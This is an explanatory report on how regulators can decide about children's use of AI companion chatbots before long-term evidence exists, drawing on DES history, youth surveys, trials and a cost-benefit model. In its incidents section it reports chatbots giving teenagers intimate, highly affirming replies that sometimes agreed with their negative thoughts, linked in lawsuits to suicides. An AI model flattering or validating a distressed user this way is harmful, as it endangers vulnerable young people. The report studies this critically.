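# Regulating under uncertainty when children are exposed before the evidence arrives

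## Why a regulator may be unable to wait for proof

Governments regulate many products that children use, including medicines, toys, social media and, lately, AI chatbots. Regulators normally want to know how a product affects children before deciding whether to allow or restrict it. For some products, they can't know this until the first users have grown up, so they have to decide without that knowledge.

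A hypothetical girl who turned 13 in 2026 talks every day to a companion chatbot, an AI system that converses like a human and can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many sessions. Chatbot use is common at her age. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a nationally representative US survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, in which 73% of 13-year-olds had used one. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a separate survey of 5,500 students, nearly two-thirds of whom used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or when in distress. Both surveys measured broader use than daily conversation with a companion chatbot.

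Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether her habit raises the risk of depression in adult life. Researchers can ask her today how she feels, but any depression would probably begin years from now. *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide* (Solmi, Radua and colleagues, 2021) pooled 192 studies to estimate when disorders begin. Among people who ever develop a depressive disorder, 3.1% have done so by age 14, 13.2% by 18 and 36.9% by 25, and the median age of onset is 30. The girl turns 18 in 2031 and 25 in 2038. A study that stopped at 18 would miss about seven in eight of the eventual cases. These figures cover depression from every cause and are not evidence that chatbots contribute to it, but they indicate how late researchers would have to look.

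### Window, cohort and latency

An exposure window is the range of ages at which an exposure may have effects that it would not have at a later age, or that could not be undone later. A cohort is all the people who pass through that window in the same years. Latency is the time between an exposure and when its effect can be measured.

Epidemiologists distinguish critical periods from sensitive periods. *A life course approach to reproductive health* describes a critical period as a limited time outside which an exposure carries no excess risk, and a sensitive period as a time when the exposure has a stronger effect than at other ages. Critical periods may be more evident in the development of biological systems, while sensitive periods are probably more common in behavior. This matters for chatbots because changes that occur in a sensitive period generally leave more room for later repair.

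Identifying the ages at which children are most sensitive to social media is slow work. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022), in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, followed 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21 through annual surveys. Girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19 tended to report lower life satisfaction a year after using social media more than they usually did. The effects were small, and treating them as causal requires strong assumptions, including that no unmeasured change in a child's life drove both social media use and life satisfaction. The data ran from 2011 to 2018, so a girl of 11 in the earliest wave was about 22 when the paper came out. For most of the survey period, the questionnaire gave Bebo, Facebook and MySpace as its examples of social websites.

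In this example, a three-year window covers ages 13 to 15, and a ten-year study runs from 2027 to 2036. Each row below gives one cohort's age in each year.

| Turns 13 in | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 | | | | | | | | | |
| 2026 | 14 | 15 | | | | | | | | |
| 2027 | 13 | 14 | 15 | | | | | | | |
| 2028 | | 13 | 14 | 15 | | | | | | |
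| 2029 | | | 13 | 14 | 15 | | | | | |
| 2030 | | | | 13 | 14 | 15 | | | | |
| 2031 | | | | | 13 | 14 | 15 | | | |
| 2032 | | | | | | 13 | 14 | 15 | | |
| 2033 | | | | | | | 13 | 14 | 15 | |
| 2034 | | | | | | | | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| 2035 | | | | | | | | | 13 | 14 |
| 2036 | | | | | | | | | | 13 |

If a study lasts ten years and the window is three years, twelve cohorts spend at least a year of their window inside the study period, and eight of them spend all of it there. In general, a study of T years and a window of W years give T + W − 1 cohorts in all, of which T − W + 1 are complete. More cohorts pass through the window during analysis, publication and lawmaking.

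Britain is preparing a study of about this length. *Adolescent Health Study*, a page from the national research funder, UKRI, describes a plan to follow around 100,000 people, aged eight to 18 when they enroll, for ten years after a two-year pilot. UKRI expected the pilot to begin in 2026, but in August the study's *YPAG Recruitment Information Pack* (2026) said that recruitment had not started. Even if the pilot begins in 2026, the ten years will end in 2038 at the earliest. The researchers plan to recruit all ages at once, which lets them observe several stages of adolescence within a few years. This helps less with a new product such as chatbots, because someone who enrolls at 18 in 2028 was 13 in 2023, when far fewer children used them.

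### Irreversible harm, unrepeatable exposure, and rules that are hard to undo

Debates about such products often run together three things that come apart in practice.

Harm may be irreversible for a person, meaning that no later treatment or change of habit undoes it. Exposure is unrepeatable for a cohort because its members are 13 to 15 only once, and no later decision can change whether they had the product at that age. A policy may also be hard to reverse, for example because the law has no end date or because an industry has grown up around the permission.

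The Conversation's *Why exposing young children to AI content could have irreversible consequences* (2026) makes two of these claims, that a whole generation would have grown up with AI before long-term studies could deliver robust evidence, and that any harmful effects may be irreversible. The first claim follows from the table above. It does not establish the second, which is an empirical question, and the article itself says that the long-term effects are unknown.

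Of the irreversibility of any harm, the unrepeatable nature of the exposure, and the difficulty of reversing a policy, lawmakers control only the last, because it depends on how they write the policy.

### Four questions

Whether a regulator really faces this problem depends on four questions.

1. Is there an exposure window? If a product acts on adults just as it acts on children, studies of adults can supply much of the evidence.
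2. Is the latency longer than the window? If it is shorter, the effect shows while the same children can still stop.
3. Can the harm be repaired later? If so, a late discovery costs the cohort some bad years but not the rest of their lives.
4. Is exposure so general that no comparison group remains? A comparison group is similar people who did not get the exposure. Without one, even a long wait may not bring proof.

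When children are vulnerable only during a limited period, any harm appears after that period has ended, and the harm can't be reversed, waiting for proof could leave those children permanently harmed. Waiting is worse still when exposure is widespread.

The questions apply to each harm separately, because one product can cause some harms that appear immediately and others that take years. If a chatbot gives a child dangerous instructions, the transcript is evidence the same day, but no transcript will show whether daily conversation with it weakens her ability to keep friends at 25.

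### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic estrogen. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, US doctors prescribed it to pregnant women from 1940 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature labor, and between 5 and 10 million Americans, mothers and children together, were exposed. *Are the Effects of DES Over?* (Zamora-León, 2021) reports that experiments from the late 1930s onward had produced tumors in mice, and that a study presented in 1953 found that the drug did not reduce miscarriages or premature deliveries. Doctors still prescribed it to about 25,000 pregnant women a year between 1960 and 1970, according to *Revisiting Estrogen for the Treatment of Endocrine-Resistant Breast Cancer*.

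*Cancer of the vagina* (2021) links clear cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix, a rare cancer, to fetal exposure to the drug DES in the first 16 weeks of pregnancy. Most patients were between 14 and 22 when they were diagnosed. A diagnosis therefore came too late to protect the patient or the children whose mothers had taken the drug since her birth.

Later care could not undo the harm to the daughters. The National Cancer Institute reports that about 1 in 1,000 developed the cancer, roughly 40 times the usual risk. Many more suffered reproductive harm. By age 45, 33% of exposed women had experienced infertility, compared with 15% of unexposed women, and 53% had delivered a baby prematurely, compared with 18%.

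DES was a lucky case on the last question, because most pregnant women never took it. *Vaginal Adenocarcinoma* estimates that about 5% of pregnant women in the United States received the drug in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, could therefore link DES to the cancer with only eight patients. They compared each patient with four women without the cancer who had been born in the same hospital within five days of her, and interviewed all the mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. The tumor's rarity in young women also helped. Until 1966 doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital had never recorded a vaginal cancer in a woman under 50, so a handful of young patients was conspicuous.

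If nearly every pregnant woman had taken DES, most of the matched women would also have had exposed mothers, and the interviews would have shown little. A common condition would also have been much harder to spot than a rare tumor. Infertility was by far the more frequent harm, but eight infertile women in one hospital would not have seemed unusual. Chatbots may present both problems, because nearly everyone may soon use them and the feared outcomes include depression, which is already common.

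Later work on DES illustrates how hard it is to measure a risk without knowing who was exposed. In *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (2022), White, Weir and colleagues had cancer registry data but no record of whose mother took the drug, so they compared women born between 1947 and 1971 with women born earlier. At ages 40 to 44, one set of registries showed 27 cases where they expected about 6, but the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 1.1 to 38.6. They note that treating a whole generation as exposed when only a small fraction was could dilute or mask the true risk. They were still estimating that risk half a century after US doctors stopped prescribing the drug in pregnancy.

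The US Food and Drug Administration told doctors to stop prescribing DES to pregnant women within months of the 1971 paper, although European doctors continued until 1978. The harm that the earlier permission had allowed lasted for the daughters' lifetimes.

Whether a drug prevents miscarriage becomes clear within nine months. A regulator who could not yet know about the cancers DES would cause could still have asked whether its benefit to the women taking it justified an unknown risk, and by 1953 researchers had evidence that it had no benefit.

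### An exposure that fails the test

Harm can be severe and irreversible without creating the problem that DES posed. A toddler may choke to death on a loose part from a toy, and the danger is greatest at the age when children put everything in their mouths. But the harm occurs within minutes, so parents and doctors know at once what happened and which toy caused it, and the regulator can order a recall while most of the children who own the toy are still unharmed. Engineers can also measure the parts before the toy goes on sale. The regulator may act too slowly or lack the power to act, but it has enough evidence, and ordinary product safety law is adequate for such cases.

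### What a restriction uses up

The table above does not favor restriction. If a government bars companion chatbots for under-16s until the ten-year study ends, the same eight cohorts pass through the whole window without them. If the chatbots turn out to help some lonely or anxious children, those children will have missed that help at 13.

Restricting exposure may also harm children by depriving them of experiences they need at a particular age. *Phenotypic Switching Resulting From Developmental Plasticity* observes that embryologists tend to study critical windows as times when something goes wrong, while language researchers often treat them as times when a child needs certain experiences in order to develop. *What's the recommended screen limit for young children*, a BOLD article by a researcher who advised on the UK's screen guidance for young children, takes a precautionary view but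 acknowledges that restricting AI toys could deprive some children of support for language development. The researcher would limit exposure where the potential risks are significant and the benefits unproven, and calls this a judgment about acceptable risk that science alone can't settle.

A complete and effective ban prevents researchers from comparing exposed and unexposed children, just as universal use does, because each leaves only one of the two groups.

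Several legal instruments let a regulator act during a latency period, though none shortens it. A provisional rule is binding, but lawmakers or regulators adopt it on incomplete evidence and mean to revise it as more comes in. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A review clause requires someone to examine the rule by a set date but leaves it in force. Under adaptive licensing, a regulator approves a product first for a limited group, then widens or withdraws the approval as evidence accumulates. A regulator requires a confirmatory study after an early approval to test whether the expected benefit is real. Mandated data access legally requires a company to let regulators, auditors or independent researchers see data it holds.

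## What is known about AI and young people, and when more will be known

Surveys give a fair picture of how children use AI, but the evidence on how it affects them is much more limited. Most of that evidence comes from adults and university students, and the better experiments concern schoolwork rather than companionship.

### Use by age

The most detailed American figures come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). In March, the group, which researches and campaigns on children and technology, surveyed 1,204 people aged 9 to 17. It counted chatbots, search summaries and image generators as AI.

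| Age | Ever use AI | Use AI daily | Have used a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 81% | 17% | 58% |
| 13–15 | 89% | 28% | 71% |
| 16–17 | 92% | 30% | 77% |

Other surveys have found higher or lower levels of use. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* covers a Pew Research Center poll of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 64% had used a chatbot. More than a quarter used one daily, and over half of those did so several times a day or more. NPR reports a figure of 90% among 5,500 students surveyed by the Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention charity. But these students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the foundation, according to its *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so they may not be typical.

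Even one organization's figures can be inconsistent. In October, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute reported that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds, and more than a third of 9-year-olds, had used a chatbot or companion. The organization's March figure for the same age group was 58%, for chatbots alone. The gap probably comes from the wording or the samples, since use is unlikely to have fallen. Policymakers can rely on the broad picture, but a ten-point difference between two surveys means little.

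In Britain, 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI, including 66% of those aged 16 and 17, according to *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator.

Most of this use is for schoolwork, information or fun. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 57% of American teenagers had searched for information with a chatbot, 54% had used one for schoolwork and 47% for entertainment. Estimates of emotional use vary much more. Ofcom found that 11% of British children had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) found that 12% of young Americans who reported mental health struggles had turned to generative AI for support. Common Sense Media found that 37% of AI users had used it to discuss feelings or personal problems. The share of young people who use AI for emotional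 support or companionship is the least certain of these figures, and the one a rule on companion chatbots most depends on.

### Incidents, lawsuits and product tests

Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025. The change followed lawsuits alleging links to teenage suicides, according to a presentation by Michael Robb, who has surveyed teenagers' use of AI companions for Common Sense Media. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) describes the transcripts in such cases as intimate and highly affirming, sometimes even agreeing with the user's negative thoughts.

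A transcript is good evidence of what a chatbot told a child, and that may be enough for a court or regulator to conclude that the company should have prevented it. But it reveals little about how common such conversations are, or what would have happened without the chatbot. Going by Pew's figure, roughly 64% of the American teenagers who died by suicide would have used a chatbot even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. Lawsuits also follow deaths and injuries, while benefits leave no comparable record, because a teenager whom a chatbot persuaded to call a helpline has no reason to sue. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of the research, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) urge caution about highly publicized reports of AI-related psychosis because long-term and population data are lacking.

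Testers can obtain transcripts without waiting for someone to get hurt. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) presented ten therapy and companion bots with three fictional teenagers who proposed harmful or ill-advised ideas, to see whether the bots would endorse them. For *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* (Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao, 2025), trained raters played young people and scored five chatbots. Klein (2025) reported in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* that Stanford researchers and Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT-5, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI for four months and concluded that teenagers should not use chatbots for mental health advice or emotional support.

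Such tests are quick and repeatable, and they suit harms that appear at once, like those from an unsafe toy. But they use skilled adults posing as children. They show what a product will do when such an adult pushes it, but not how often real children push it that way or whether they come to harm. The results also go out of date as companies release newer models, which OpenAI and Google have both done since the four-month test ended.

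### Surveys and the direction of cause

In Common Sense Media's survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. In the Jed Foundation's data, students who turned to AI in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. The foundation's head of research, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that the data could not show whether AI was contributing to the distress or distressed students were turning to AI.

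Researchers who follow the same people over time can check which change came first, but such studies of adolescents are rare. Nagata and colleagues describe one study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict worse mental health afterward.

The longest panel concerns adults. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 people in four Western countries for 12 months. Greater use of social chatbots predicted greater loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, only the reverse held, with people who felt less connected going on to use chatbots more. Together, these studies give more support to the idea that unhappy people seek out chatbots than to the idea that chatbots make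 people unhappy, though both could be true. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data point to an effect in both directions.

What people use AI for seems to matter at least as much as how much they use it. Nagata and colleagues cite a study of young adults in which using generative AI for emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety, while using it for learning was associated with less depression, anxiety and loneliness. These associations may arise because happier people use AI differently.

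Users report both benefits and harms. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzes 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and companion chatbots. The posters described comfort, recognition, exploring their identity and rehearsing relationships, but also dependence, guilt and disrupted schoolwork. People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are presumably more attached to it than most users, so the posts show what can happen but not how often. In Common Sense Media's survey, 40% of the children who used AI had practiced conversations or social skills with it, and the share was higher among those who found it hard to make friends. If these children benefit from the practice, they would lose the most from a ban.

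### Experiments with companion chatbots

An experiment avoids the problem of which way causation runs, because chance decides who uses the product. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika, a popular companion, or to play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes the results for the 183 participants. The chatbot had no overall effect on their social health, loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

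That result is reassuring only about large effects. With 183 people in two groups, a simple comparison of final scores would usually detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations (a common measure of how much scores vary). Detecting a difference of 0.1, which could still matter across millions of children, would take about 3,100 people.

Some trials have found benefits. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, whose review of research on AI in education came out in November 2026, include two that bear on well-being:

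- In a trial with 486 American undergraduates, six weeks with a well-being app called Flourish improved resilience, belonging and loneliness. It had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.
- In a trial with 134 university students, two weeks of daily talks with an AI companion about personal dilemmas raised their confidence in social situations, compared with keeping a journal.

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which pooled a wider set of trials, found that chatbots generally relieved distress and encouraged healthy behavior among adolescents and young adults. Results were most reliable for retrieval chatbots, which choose from replies that people have written in advance, and varied more for generative chatbots, the kind most children now use. The trials tested products built to help and followed their users for weeks, so an entertainment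 companion designed to hold a teenager's attention for months may have different effects.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned minors to use a companion chatbot or go without one. The closest study, by Kim and colleagues, showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short conversations in which a chatbot advised a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot was warm and promised always to be there, while in the other it gave similar advice but noted that AI has no feelings. On five-point scales, the adolescents rated the warm version as more human (4.03 against 3.30) and felt closer to it (3.62 against 2.83). Those who preferred it had poorer relationships with family and peers than the others, and more stress and anxiety.

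The experiment is sound evidence that a chatbot's manner, which a company could change, affects how children see it. It does not show whether warmth leads to dependence, because the children only read conversations and never had one. Kim and colleagues conclude that children saw the plainer style as similarly helpful, but its average helpfulness rating was 3.88, against 4.29 for the warmer style, a wider gap than the one for trust. A rule requiring the plain style might therefore make chatbots somewhat less useful to children.

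### Trials in schools

Researchers have run far more experiments on AI in education than on AI companionship. The Stanford review drew on 1,686 papers on AI in education, and only 52 met its standard for causal evidence. Many of the rest were not designed to measure effects. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 used an experiment or a comparable design, and 32 of those met the standard. Forty-two of the 52 concern AI tools for students, and most of the recent ones took place in universities.

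The best-known study is a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students in Turkey, who practiced math in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. Some had ordinary access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, while others used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answers. The students with ordinary access did better while practicing but then scored 17% lower on an exam without AI. The hint-based version largely prevented this drop in scores.

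Later results don't all agree. Among 199 American college students who received feedback from GPT-5, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation scored higher on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. The Turkish trial remains good evidence that a chatbot can weaken learning, but it doesn't measure the general effect of current chatbots. The other large or well-controlled studies of school-age students have had mixed results.

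| Students | AI tool | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,423 in grades 7–8, Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini Guided Learning, in pairs, for eight weeks | Usual math lessons | Math scores 0.258 standard deviations higher |
| 6,997 in grades 6–8, United States | AI tutor added to a math practice platform | The same platform without it | No overall gain on a delayed test |
| 2,045 in grade 6, United States | Reading and writing tool with AI feedback | Usual English lessons | About eight points higher on the state test |
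| 344 aged 14–15, England | GPT-3.5 chatbot for studying two texts | Taking notes | Note-takers understood and remembered more |

Google and a partner ran the Sierra Leone trial, which tested Google's own product. The American reading study compared schools without assigning them at random, so other differences between the schools may explain part of the gain.

Walker and colleagues judge that, overall, AI helps students more when they use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, though neither use has consistent effects. American teenagers often have AI produce work for them. In Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70% of teenagers used AI for schoolwork, and nearly two-thirds of those used it in ways the researchers classed as offloading critical thinking.

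A restriction on children's own use would not address one of the effects in the review. When Turkish teachers received an AI assistant for planning lessons and writing materials, their students' motivation and confidence fell, although nobody had told the students about the assistant.

### Are some ages more sensitive than others?

For social media, the main attempt to identify sensitive ages is still the analysis by Orben and colleagues. In it, extra use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at ages 11 to 13 for girls, 14 and 15 for boys, and 19 for both. Lower life satisfaction also predicted more use later, regardless of age. Even if lawmakers accept these sensitive ages, a single age limit fits them badly. A limit of 13 would not cover boys at 14 and 15, and no law for minors would cover 19-year-olds.

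Nobody has yet done the equivalent for AI. It would take several years of data on the same children across many ages, and Nagata and colleagues call longitudinal evidence among adolescents "especially limited". There are still reasons to expect sensitivity. Emotional responses mature earlier than the capacity to regulate them, and adolescents care intensely about their peers. Kim and colleagues cite research in which children under 15 were especially ready to treat chatbots as human friends. Their own experiment cannot test this, because the parents in it were choosing a chatbot for their child, not for themselves.

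Nagata and colleagues put the peak age of onset for mental disorders at 14.5, and most American children have used a chatbot before then. Many disorders will therefore first appear after a child has started using a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot contributed. Comparing the same children before and after they start will not show whether chatbots contributed unless researchers also follow similar children who did not start.

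### Why the evidence arrives late

Products change faster than researchers can study them. The England trial in the table, published in 2026, used GPT-3.5. The Stanford review came out in November and covers papers published up to June, many of which studied earlier models. Older findings still have some value because students may rely on newer models in similar ways, but a regulator can't assume that the effects will be the same size.

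Trials are also too short to detect harms that may take years to appear, such as depression that begins at 25. The companion trials ran for two to six weeks. In the school research, a study of Brazilian undergraduates left 45 days between the lesson and the final test, which counts as a long follow-up.

Most studies of everyday use depend on what children remember and choose to tell. Ofcom found that many children did not seem to distinguish between AI tools, so their answers about which ones they use are doubtful. Children's judgments about how much AI helps them are no more reliable. The English students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful than notes, although they learned less with it.

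Companies hold the records that would settle much of this, including the time, length and content of every conversation. One study in the Stanford review shows how such records can reveal effects that surveys would miss. Researchers obtained 3.2 million interactions from ALEKS, an online math platform, and compared problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with graph problems that they could not. After ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer in supervised tests fell by about 25% on the easily pasted problems relative to the graph problems. Outside researchers have no comparable data for companion chatbots, which raises the question of whether the law should mandate access.

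### Studies due to report

| Study | Whom it covers | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| University of North Carolina study of chatbots and companionship | Middle school students in one US state | Close to publication in October 2026 |
| Full review of causal research on AI in education, by Walker and colleagues' team | Mainly school and university students | Spring 2027 |
| Further editions of Common Sense Media's survey of AI use | New groups of Americans aged 9 to 17 | Over the coming years |
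| Britain's Adolescent Health Study | About 100,000 people, aged 8 to 18 at enrollment | Ten years of follow-up complete in 2038 at the earliest |

Evaluations of age limits for social media will add to these. The American surveys will track how use changes, but they cannot follow individual children over time because each survey questions a new group. The British study follows the same children, and its researchers may well publish results from the early rounds long before 2038.

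If the girl who turned 13 in 2026 lived in Britain, she could enroll at 15, when full recruitment might begin, and the researchers could follow her until she was 25. They would have missed her first two years with the chatbot and would need her memory or the company's logs to study them.

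## Working out what waiting and acting each cost

Britain's Adolescent Health Study will follow its participants until at least 2038, and a dozen more cohorts will have turned 13 by then. A regulator has to choose a policy for each cohort, and both allowing a product and restricting it have downsides. A small model helps compare these downsides. Its numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones for companion chatbots.

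### The break-even probability

Suppose a million children enter the exposure window each year, and the regulator decides whether each year's cohort may use the product. Every child who uses it gains a benefit, B. If the product is harmful, every user also suffers a harm, H. The regulator puts the probability that it is harmful at p.

B and H are averages over all users, measured in the same unit, such as money or years of healthy life. An H of 10 could mean that every user loses 10 units or that one user in a hundred loses 1,000. The cancer that DES caused would count in the model as a very large loss multiplied by about 1 in 1,000.

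The expected gain from letting one child use the product is B − pH, and the gain from restricting it is zero. Allowing the product is therefore better when p is smaller than B/H. B/H is the break-even probability, at which the expected harm from allowing the product equals the benefit lost by restricting it.

If B is 1 and H is 10, the break-even probability is 10%, so a regulator who is 80% sure that such a product is safe should still restrict it. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of B to H, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. It also stays the same if 30% of children evade the ban, as long as they get the same product as before, because the ban then prevents 70% of the harm and forgoes 70% of the benefit. Lawmakers and courts may demand more or less evidence than this before they act.

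### Either default needs a comparison group

Suppose a product gives each child who uses it 1 unit of benefit, but has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case it does each of them 10 units of harm. The expected loss is 1 unit per child, because 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1. Allowing the product for five years exposes five million children, for an expected loss of 5 million units, so restricting it is better.

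But the product has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case each cohort would have gained a million units from it. A ban that yields no evidence therefore forgoes an expected 0.8 million units a year for as long as it lasts.

A study could end that loss. If the regulator lets 5% of each cohort use the product for five years, 250,000 children each have an expected loss of one unit, for a total of 0.25 million. If the study settles the question, the gain of 0.8 million a year will exceed that total in about four months. Whether 50,000 children a year are enough, and whether researchers may ethically expose them, depends on the outcome being studied and the study's design.

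If the probability of harm is only 5%, each user gains half a unit in expectation, so permitting the product is the better choice. But each user loses nine units on balance if the product is harmful, so knowing whether it is harmful would be worth 0.05 × 9 million, or 0.45 million units a year. Keeping 5% of each cohort unexposed for five years forgoes 0.125 million units of expected benefit, which a decisive answer would make up for in just over three months.

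| Probability of harm | Better default | Cost of a 5% comparison group for five years | Yearly gain from a decisive answer | Time to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Allow | 0.225 million | 0.09 million | 2.5 years |
| 5% | Allow | 0.125 million | 0.45 million | 3 months |
| 10% | Either | 0 | 0.9 million | At once |
| 20% | Restrict | 0.25 million | 0.8 million | 4 months |
| 50% | Restrict | 1 million | 0.5 million | 2 years |

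Finding out whether a product harms children requires comparing children who use it with children who don't, so a restriction has to leave some children with access and a permission has to leave some without. Evidence is most valuable at the break-even probability of harm, where restricting and permitting the product look equally good. At that point, putting some children under the other policy also involves no expected loss, so the regulator has the strongest reason to try both policies on different children.

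### Latency, discounting and weak studies

These figures assume that the answer arrives after five years and is correct. If the effect takes longer to appear, the comparison group costs no more, but the benefit comes later. The next table shows the value of the answer for the product with a 20% chance of harm. It includes the gain of 0.8 million units in every later year, with future years discounted at 3%. On the same basis, the study costs 0.24 million units.

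| Answer arrives after | Value if the product never changes | Value if each year brings a 20% chance that the answer no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 23.7 million | 1.0 million |
| 10 years | 20.4 million | 0.29 million |
| 15 years | 17.6 million | 0.08 million |

By itself, a long wait for results hardly weakens the case for a study, but it can destroy that case when the product changes quickly, as AI products do. A study that takes 15 years should therefore examine something likely to outlast any one model, such as whether a chatbot that promises always to be there makes children dependent on it.

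Discounting also raises the break-even probability, because the benefit comes at 13 and the harm may come at 25. At 3% a year, a harm of 10 units shrinks to 7.0 over those 12 years, and the break-even probability rises from 10% to 14%. At 7%, the harm shrinks to 4.4 and the break-even probability rises to 23%, so the product with a 20% chance of harm would be allowed. The choice of rate involves a value judgment about whether depression at 25 should count for less than company at 13, and a regulator who doesn't state that judgment openly may decide the case without anyone noticing.

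Weak studies are worth much less than decisive ones. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the product is harmful or safe, the yearly gain for the product with a 20% chance of harm falls from 0.8 million units to 0.28 million, since the study will sometimes clear a harmful product. If the study is right only 65% of the time, a reassuring result lowers the probability of harm from 20% to about 12%, which is still above the break-even probability. The regulator would then keep the restriction whatever the study found, and the children in the study would have run the risk for nothing. In this example, a study has to be right about 69% of the time before it is worth anything.

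A regulator can shorten the wait by measuring an outcome that appears earlier, but this makes the study weaker. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, describes this problem in medicine, where trials often record an early substitute for the outcome that matters to patients. Enrolling more people does not reduce the resulting errors, and only measuring for longer removes them. Similarly, a trial that records loneliness at 14 leaves depression at 25 uncertain, even with a million participants.

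### Quasi-option value and where it fits badly

The model may seem to leave out an advantage of restriction, which is that a regulator can lift a ban later but can't undo children's exposure to a product it allowed. Quasi-option value is economists' term for the extra value of a choice that keeps later choices open while information is still coming in. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) showed that it exists even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

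The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that could become farmland. The government knows what farming would earn but not what the forest is worth. Clearing the forest is irreversible, but a government that waits can learn the forest's value before deciding whether to clear it. The quasi-option value is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better choice that the government could commit to today. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

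Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that the news must be able to change the decision. If every possible finding would lead to the same choice, the quasi-option value is zero, just as the study that was right 65% of the time was worth nothing.

Clearing a forest removes it for every later year, but a new cohort of children arrives each year. If a regulator lets children who turn 13 in 2026 use a chatbot, their exposure can't be undone, though the regulator doesn't have to let the next cohort use it. H already includes the lasting damage to the first cohort, so adding a premium for irreversibility would count that damage twice.

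This example uses the product with a 5% chance of harm over 25 years and assumes that a decisive answer arrives from abroad after five years, whatever the regulator does. Without discounting, the expected gains are as follows.

| Policy | Expected gain over 25 years |
|---|---|
| Ban throughout | 0 |
| Allow throughout | 12.5 million |
| Ban for five years, then follow the evidence | 19 million |
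| Allow for five years, then follow the evidence | 21.5 million |

If the regulator could never withdraw permission, the last policy would be unavailable, and waiting would beat allowing the product by 6.5 million units. That difference is the quasi-option value. If the regulator can withdraw permission, the best policy is to allow the product at once, because the first five cohorts gain 2.5 million units and later cohorts lose nothing.

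Real policies fall between these cases. Permission can become harder to withdraw as children form habits, schools plan lessons around a product, and companies lobby to protect their income from it. In this example, waiting is the better policy if the chance that regulators will be unable to withdraw permission exceeds about 28%.

Bans can become permanent too, perhaps because companies leave the market or because no politician wants to be the one who lifted a child safety law. For the product with a 20% chance of harm, a five-year ban saves 5 million units compared with allowing it. If the ban then stays in place for another 20 years whatever the evidence, it forgoes an expected 16 million. So if a ban has more than about a 31% chance of becoming permanent and a permission has none, the regulator does better to allow this product even though it fails the break-even test. The OECD describes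 a similar conflict in climate policy, where waiting risks irreversible warming and acting commits money that nobody can recover.

Economists have rarely measured quasi-option value. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which this value justified more conservation but mattered much less than the ordinary values of forest and farmland. A regulator with limited time should probably estimate B, H and p first, then ask how hard each policy would be to reverse.

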